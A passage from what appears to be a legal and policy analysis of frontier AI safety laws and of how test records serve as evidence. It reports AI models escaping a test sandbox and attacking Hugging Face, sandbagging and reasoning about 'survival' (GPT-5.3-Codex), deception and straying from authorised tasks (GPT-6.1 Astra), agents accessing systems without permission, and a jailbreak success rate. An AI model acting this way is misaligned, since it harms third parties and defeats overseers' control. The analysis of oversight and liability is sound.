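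Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, including the evaluations behind their risk decisions, by the time they release a model in the EU. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act.

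| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Models above 10^25 operations |
| Published at or before release | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
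| Sent in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Model Report; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
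| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

For big companies, the European fines are much larger than those in the three states. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million in Europe. In the three states, a violation might cost the same developer less than delaying a launch by a day.

### How a filing becomes evidence

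Suppose a large developer finds on 3 March that its new model can break into a company's network without human help. Its framework bars the release of such a model until a filter blocks 95% of hacking requests. On 20 March the filter blocks only 80%. The developer releases the model anyway on 1 April, and in June criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

If the developer describes the model's hacking abilities in a transparency report published on 1 April, the hospital can use the report to prove what the developer knew at launch, without a subpoena.

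If the developer also wrote that its filter met its own standard, the log from 20 March would show that the statement was false. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. They exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer might qualify for this exemption if a faulty dashboard had shown 95%, but not if the person who wrote the report had seen the real figure.

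The framework and the log together would show that the developer broke its own rule. In an ordinary negligence case, a company's internal policy is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. Under SB 53, failing to follow the published framework is itself a violation, even if nobody is hurt. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misunderstood its framework could still owe a penalty, though perhaps a smaller one.

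A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original text for five years. Both requirements could help investigators, and a claimant can ask for the original text in discovery. The retention rule does not cover test logs that the developer never included in the document.

Large developers in California must also let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The California Legislature requires them to share these reports, and their responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any accused in a report. This could help a claimant seeking punitive damages show that a warning had reached senior people.

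Confidential filings are harder for claimants to get than public ones, though they may be more informative. Exemptions from public records laws stop a family or journalist from getting the documents from the state. These exemptions do not make the developer's own copies privileged, so a claimant who has already sued can request them in discovery. The claimant can also request an American developer's copy of a Model Report it sent to EU regulators.

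### Whether private plaintiffs can use a violation

The developer's failure to publish a report would not by itself give the hospital grounds to sue. New York and Illinois both state that their laws create no private right of action, and in California only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. All three states preserve people's rights under other laws, so the hospital could still sue for negligence, and it could use the developer's filings as evidence.

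The plaintiff could also argue that violating SB 53 creates a presumption of negligence under California law, because the statute is partly meant to prevent cyberattacks. The developer could answer that the legislature was concerned with disasters that harm more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, not with smaller attacks.

Causation would also depend on which duty the developer broke. A missing report would rarely cause an attack, because criminals can misuse a model whether or not the developer describes its tests. But if the developer had followed its framework, it would have withheld the model until the filter worked, and the attack might not have happened.

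California's Unfair Competition Law might provide another way to sue, because it lets people who have lost money or property challenge "unlawful" business practices. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim to rely on violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had removed that law's private right of action. A customer who paid for a model because of false claims about its safeguards might similarly base a claim on violations of SB 53. Courts have not settled this, and a successful customer could get a refund or a court order but not damages for an injury.

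Employees have clearer rights under SB 53. If staff responsible for critical safety risks have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer is violating the act, the developer cannot retaliate against them for telling the attorney general. Staff who face retaliation can sue, and test records might become public through such a lawsuit even if no user was injured.

The EU's AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive may help them, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the type of damage that occurred. A claimant would need to persuade the court that the AI Act's testing duties are such requirements. That argument seems stronger against a developer that skipped its tests than against one that filed a good report late.

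### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first model it would treat as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

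The safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require them. OpenAI answered that they were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

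OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) would be important evidence for both sides. It acknowledges that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cybersecurity rating triggered the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI says it meant them to apply only when such a rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promises to clarify this in future versions. The note supports OpenAI's account of its intent, but it also shows that OpenAI knew when it released the model that a reader could reasonably understand the framework differently.

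SB 53 doesn't tell courts how to interpret an unclear framework. A judge could borrow the rule from contract law that unclear wording counts against the party that wrote it. There is a good argument for this, because the public cannot hold a company to an intention it never published. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode went further, saying the wording did not look ambiguous to him. But a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule it wrote voluntarily and sincerely understood differently.

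If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, the system card would help the state prove that safeguards were missing. OpenAI wrote that it monitored the model's internal use asynchronously, so the checks did not run in time to prevent harm. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI thought the results of five months of this monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

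If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the dispute is about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark. Other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations, it solved none of the challenges.

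OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Weak tests make the second approach risky. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

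OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework before the launch. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. OpenAI had to do this only if the note in the system card narrowed what the framework required, rather than just clarifying it. The 30-day period is a weakness in the law, because it seems to allow a developer to lower its standards on the day of a launch and tell the public a month later.

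The allegation has not produced a public finding. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. In its suit over that attack, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". However, the first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

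The case shows a problem with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 mostly requires a company to choose a safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it. A precise plan makes violations easy to prove, so if courts excuse companies whose plans are ambiguous, lawyers will have a reason to recommend ambiguous plans. New York may reduce this problem slightly by requiring developers to describe their procedures "in detail", a phrase that California's law omits.

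### Why the Hugging Face attack largely escaped SB 53

SB 53 probably did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack was serious enough for California to sue. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Nobody was reported hurt, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

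SB 53 also counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident, even without an injury, if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive the company, so an investigator could argue that the exception did not apply.

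OpenAI could still reasonably argue that breaking through a control is not necessarily deception, since its models escaped by exploiting a flaw in a service that fetched software. The state would need evidence from the logs that agents hid what they were doing or misled a monitoring system. It would also need to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which might be easier to prove for agents that attacked another company.

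OpenAI would have had 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services, and the report would have been confidential, so the public might not have learned anything from it. The New York and Illinois laws set shorter deadlines but use the same definition of an incident, so they would not require reports of more incidents. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and has no $1 billion minimum, so it might cover an attack of this size more easily.

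SB 53's rules on internal use may be more relevant. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI had assessed the danger of agents escaping from tests, officials may have received a summary before the attack. That summary could help show what the company knew, but the public would have had no right to see it.

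The Unfair Competition Law may also suit the attorney general better than SB 53, because the state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew a statement was misleading. Under SB 53, the company could defend a false statement about catastrophic risk as reasonable and made in good faith.

### Outside auditors and evaluators

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them by statute. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

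The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Missing a deadline does not itself violate a statute. But a state could sue a company for deception if it tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls when it has not hired one. Hiring an auditor also does not mean publishing the findings, and an unpublished audit would help the public only if someone later obtained it.

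SB 53 has a similar gap, because a large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved but not everything they concluded. OpenAI went further in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found cases in which the model deliberately underperformed and reasoned about "optimizing for survival". A developer that wrote only "Apollo Research tested the model for deception" might satisfy the requirement about outside involvement while giving readers a much better impression of the model.

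Evaluators can correct that impression only if their contracts let them publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

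Whether an evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish affects how useful its report is as evidence. If it needs permission, its silence doesn't show that it found nothing wrong. A favourable report is more credible when the evaluator can publish without permission, because the developer could not have suppressed an unfavourable one. Redactions weaken this inference, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

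Delaying disclosure can matter as much as redacting it. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw a week before launch and publishes three months later, the report may still prove what the developer knew, but it comes too late to warn the first users.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reason to withhold some test results, because a detailed report might help competitors copy a valuable technique or help attackers defeat a safeguard. The state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

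xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California responded that the law does not require companies to reveal trade secrets and asks only for factual and commercial information, as MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports. The case has gone to appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief supporting California, says that the outcome could influence transparency laws across the country.

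A trade-secret challenge to SB 53 would probably be weaker, because the law allows redactions and asks for summaries rather than data. A failure rate also reveals much less about how a company built its model than a list of its training data would. A developer might do better with a free speech argument. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A count of test failures is more clearly factual, but a developer's judgment that a catastrophic risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion.

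The security concern is stronger, though it applies more to methods than to scores. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how a developer can disclose scores without disclosing methods. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past safeguards for many different requests. The jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when testers allowed up to 200 attempts. OpenAI did not publish the jailbreak and kept details useful to attackers in an internal report.

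An attacker learns from these figures that the safeguards can fail, which a determined attacker would probably assume anyway. The figures are much more informative for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the safeguards. Someone suing OpenAI over a cyberattack could also use the result to show that the company knew about the weakness at release. The jailbreak itself would be more useful to an attacker than to a jury, because jurors wouldn't need to read it to learn how easily testers found it.

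Developers still decide what to redact. California law requires them to justify redactions, but nobody has to approve the justification before publication. A company could hide an embarrassing failure rate by calling it sensitive, and readers might have no way to tell.

Illinois's auditors could catch improper redactions because they can compare the redacted and unredacted versions, and they must check compliance with the rules on redactions and false statements. The attorney general may see less, because the Illinois General Assembly entitles the state to a copy of the audit report with permitted redactions. Officials who suspected that a developer had removed too much might need a subpoena to find out.

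## Rules and proposals that would tie release to test results

A developer can obey a disclosure law and still release a model that failed its tests. If the law required only disclosure, the company whose filter blocked 80% of hacking requests, short of the 95% set in its own framework, could publish the 80% figure and release the model the same day. Under a duty to act, it would also have to respond to the shortfall, for example by delaying the launch, restricting who could use the model or withdrawing it.

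SB 53 creates a limited duty of this kind by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. But the developer writes that framework, and no official has to approve it. The table lists five ways to create a duty to act and how each might stop the hacking model.

| Form | What would stop the release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own threshold | The filter's 80% score falls short of 95% | The developer |
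| A ban on unreasonably risky releases | The remaining danger is unreasonable | The developer, then a court if the state sues |
| Government approval | The developer has not shown that the model meets the standard | An agency, before release |
| A power to block | The agency finds that the model is too dangerous | An agency, before or after release |
| A court order | A claimant proves that the release would be unlawful | A judge |

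Approval and blocking powers have opposite effects when there is doubt about a model's safety tests. The developer cannot release the model if it needs approval first, but it can if the agency has to find danger before blocking a release.

As long as safety tests remain as inconclusive as they are now, the burden of proof may matter more than where a law sets its threshold. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, METR accepted the company's conclusion but not its evidence. If the law had required Anthropic to rule out misalignment, an agency that agreed with METR would have had to refuse approval. If the law had instead required the agency to prove the models were dangerous, the agency could not have blocked them.

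### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes hold a model back without a regulator's order. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

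OpenAI set the alignment standard itself. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework included no threshold for deception. The company could have waived the standard unless it was part of a published framework that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow.

The decision shows that a developer can apply such a threshold to a commercially important model. The delay was fairly short, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company might choose differently if it had no replacement nearly ready or if a rival was about to launch. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), though, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

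In court, OpenAI could cite the decision as evidence of care, as Meta did with the chatbot it never launched. The decision could also help claimants, because someone injured by GPT-6.2 could ask for its scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. If the scores were similar, OpenAI would have to explain why it accepted them in November after finding them unacceptable in September.

### The release bans that California and New York dropped

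In 2024, California nearly banned the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

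The developer would have decided first whether the risk was reasonable. If the attorney general disagreed, he or she could have sued and tried to prove the case under the ordinary civil standard. For a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power might have owed $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

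This works like negligence law, except that no one has to be injured. In the hacking example, the state could have used the 80% result and the developer's own 95% standard as evidence that the risk was unreasonable. The developer could have replied that 95% was a cautious target and that its other safeguards, such as account bans, made up the difference. At launch, neither side could have been sure of the outcome.

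That uncertainty was one reason developers disliked the bill. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that an early version would seriously hinder development in California and encourage a patchwork of state rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the computing threshold but left out the ban.

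The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state removed the ban when it amended the act to resemble California's law.

### Europe's acceptance criteria and China's pass marks

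The EU's code of practice goes further than the three state laws. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the criteria must include measurable tiers of risk and a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests. If the risks are unacceptable, a signatory must respond, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

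A company could write lenient criteria, but under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. The Commission would have to justify its request, so a model can reach the European market before any official has judged it safe.

China sets minimum test scores for generative AI services. Since August 2023, companies offering these services to the public have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if the services can influence public opinion. In practice, the authorities must accept a company's filing before it launches. Under technical requirements published in 2024, the company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank and have people check the replies, at least 90% of which must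 be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on these requirements.

The limit on refusals is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise pass. But the company can run the tests itself, and many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other people's legal rights. Passing therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

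### The three bills before Congress

Support in Washington for licensing AI models has risen and fallen. In 2023, OpenAI called for licences for powerful models. Interest then shifted to having companies publish and follow safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. A 2025 bill would have made the Energy Department responsible for approving models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

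By early December 2026, three serious bills had been proposed, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
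|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Rule for release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| How the government can stop a model | Refuse approval or block it | Block its release or issue an emergency order | Block it if it is dangerous |

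Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so the government could withhold approval until the developer had produced enough evidence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

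Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company released it or used it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill's emergency power has a higher bar. It would apply when models pose "a serious and immediate danger", Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028, by which time several generations of models could have appeared.

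The SAFE draft would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. To enforce a limit on growth, officials would have to compare successive models on the same scale. Measuring growth is harder than measuring a single model, because an error in either model's score distorts the result.

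The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the release decision to the developer. Its first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), would have required a large developer to set its own risk thresholds, test its models against them and use the results to decide whether to deploy each model or use it internally. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have had to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they kept risk at an acceptable level. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the revised bill.

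The July text counted risk as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. This standard is permissive because it does not require developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose officials expect a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and see a 10% chance that it will cause a $100 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had refused to install a $50 million filter that would have halved the danger. Under the Hand formula, that refusal would plainly be negligent, because the filter would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. A verifier might still demand the filter.

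The July text did give verifiers a strong reason to put their warnings in writing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to pose unacceptable risks, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. If the developer ignored a written warning and somebody was hurt, the warning would be strong evidence of conscious disregard.

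Developers that broke the transparency rules could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties for a breach lasting months could far exceed SB 53's maximum. OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside reviews, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

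The July bill was much vaguer about the regulator. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have written most of the detailed rules, some of them within 180 days. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the only basis for the position was one line in the bill's definitions.

### When the government could block a model

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September proposal from Senate negotiators that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but would also have overridden state AI laws.

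Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated to lawmakers, would give the government a narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

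Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

The outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have differed under these proposals. The problems reportedly found in testing are good reasons to delay a model, but they fall well short of showing that more than 50 people are about to be hurt. If OpenAI had decided to release Astra, the government probably could not have blocked it under Anthropic's draft. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could have withheld approval until OpenAI fixed the problems. Under the SAFE draft, the outcome would have depended on whether the government's standards covered deception.

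An imminence requirement protects developers from officials who block models on speculation. But the clearest evidence of imminent danger may come from an accident. A regulator who sees a model hide its actions in tests may not know whether or when this behavior will lead to a disaster.

These release rules might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out while the company was testing them. The SAFE draft requires tests before internal use, but someone still has to run those tests safely. A rule requiring secure testing environments would have addressed that risk more directly.

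### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a California court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the four nonprofits allege that the companies are building systems that they know to be dangerous and cannot reliably control.

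Their main evidence is statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", Mark Zuckerberg's concerns about keeping control of superintelligence, and a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

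These statements would make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody foresaw such risks. But most of them are about AI in general or future systems, and Altman's and Musk's are more than ten years old. A judge deciding whether to stop a release would want evidence about that particular model. Anthropic could cite METR's conclusion about its July models as such evidence.

The nonprofits also allege that, in recent incidents, AI agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. These incidents are better evidence that the developers do not fully control their current models, but the harm was far smaller than the disasters the nonprofits are suing to prevent.

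In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers had already expressed doubts about suits of this kind. The first obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. The Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, so a fear of future catastrophe is not enough. The California Supreme Court held in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) that a nonprofit can meet this requirement if it spent its own resources, not counting the cost of the lawsuit, responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Staff time spent warning the public about rogue agents might qualify.

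The nonprofits must then show that the companies did something unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Building a risky product is not in itself illegal. Unauthorised access to computers is often illegal, but California's computer crime law generally requires someone to act knowingly, and the companies would say they did not know about their agents' intrusions or want them.

The remedy may be the hardest problem, because a judge who ordered the companies to stop developing dangerous models would have to decide which models count, which tests they must pass and who checks the results. In Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital (2007), a California appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim over staffing in nursing homes, because deciding it would have meant doing a state agency's job. The AI companies could argue that courts are even less suited to setting safety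 standards for their models.

A narrower order would have a better chance. For example, a judge could bar a company from testing hacking agents on any system connected to the internet until an outside expert confirms that the agents cannot get out. Such an order would be easy to understand, and OpenAI's logs could help justify it.

### Whether thresholds reward weak tests

The best argument for a threshold is that it limits what a company can do under pressure. If a rule had barred release at a failure rate above 2%, the committee in the imaginary chatbot case would have had to delay the launch or knowingly break the rule.

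A company whose launch date depends on a test result has a reason to choose an easier test. It might use short conversations, stop after the first good result, or train the model on questions like those in the test. Disclosure rules also create this incentive, but it is stronger when a bad score blocks release.

One reply is to let someone other than the developer choose the tests, as government evaluators would under the SAFE draft. Another is to treat weak evidence as a failure, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating. If a law did the same, a developer would gain nothing by skipping a test, but some safe models would stay off the market because nobody knows how to prove that they are safe.

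Even an honestly run test can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A chatbot that gives acceptable replies 89% of the time, slightly below China's 90% threshold, would still pass about 17% of tests that each use a random sample of 1,000 questions. If the company could take five fresh samples and report only the best, the chatbot would have about a 60% chance of passing.

A regulator could require the company to report every attempt, and could raise the pass mark to allow for chance. The regulator would need about 917 acceptable replies out of 1,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%. The chatbot with a true rate of 89% would then pass less than 1% of the time. But a chatbot with a true rate of 92%, which meets the 90% standard, would fail about a third of the time. A larger sample would make both errors less likely, and would cost little for a chatbot.

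Adding questions to a test will not help if the test measures the wrong thing or the model detects that it is being tested. Thresholds therefore make most sense for failures that testers can count in realistic conditions, such as harmful replies in long conversations. No accepted test can yet measure hidden misalignment, so a numerical threshold for it could give false confidence. Officials would do better to judge all the evidence and explain their decision in writing.

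### Delay and political discretion

Government approval would add a reviewer with no financial stake in the launch. An official reviewing the chatbot could have read the tester's report and asked why the committee turned down a three-week delay. Anticipating that question, the committee might have ordered the retest itself.

An approval process also takes time, and an agency with too few staff would either hold up every release or approve models without studying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that CAISI's capacity would determine how much force such a rule had. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for now, though it would become less true if many more companies trained such models.

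Delaying a release can also make people less safe. If a new chatbot handles suicidal users better than the one it replaces, every week of review leaves them with the worse version. An agency could review a replacement quickly when there is good evidence that it clearly improves on the old model and has no dangerous new abilities.

The other main worry is that officials with the power to refuse a release could use it politically, to punish a company that had criticised the president or favour one that had supported him. They might also become too close to the companies they regulate. Biometric Update notes that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

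Courts offer some protection against arbitrary decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can ask a federal judge to set one aside, and written standards make arbitrariness easier to prove. But judges often defer to agencies on technical and security questions, and a model could be obsolete before the case ended. An overly generous approval is harder to challenge, since people who might be harmed later may not have standing to sue.

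Politics could influence release decisions even if no statute required approval. If Hashim and colleagues are right that the MONITOR Act would formalise what the administration already does, officials already have discretion over releases, and companies lack the published criteria and right of appeal that a good statute would provide.

Approval would also affect later injury suits. A government evaluator's report could help either side, because federal courts generally admit the factual findings of an official investigation in civil cases unless there is reason to distrust them. A developer might also argue that approval bars the suit entirely. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's claims under state law, because the medical device statute barred states from adding different requirements. A year later, in Wyeth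 v. Levine, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug, because Congress had not shown that it wanted approval to block such suits. The three bills leave stronger state laws in place, so an injured user could argue that approval under any of them should not block a suit either.

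## Whether liability discourages testing, and how the law could respond

Developers still choose most of their own tests, whatever Congress decides about release. A test that finds a serious flaw creates evidence against the developer, which the developer could avoid by not running the test. Lawyers and economists have worried for decades that liability discourages companies from looking for unknown dangers, even though it makes them more careful about the ones they know.

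### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives AI developers another reason not to test their models. Test records can help an injured person prove that a model causes a certain kind of harm. They can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. He accepts that a developer can cite its testing as proof of care, and that fear of bad publicity would discourage some tests even if nobody could sue.

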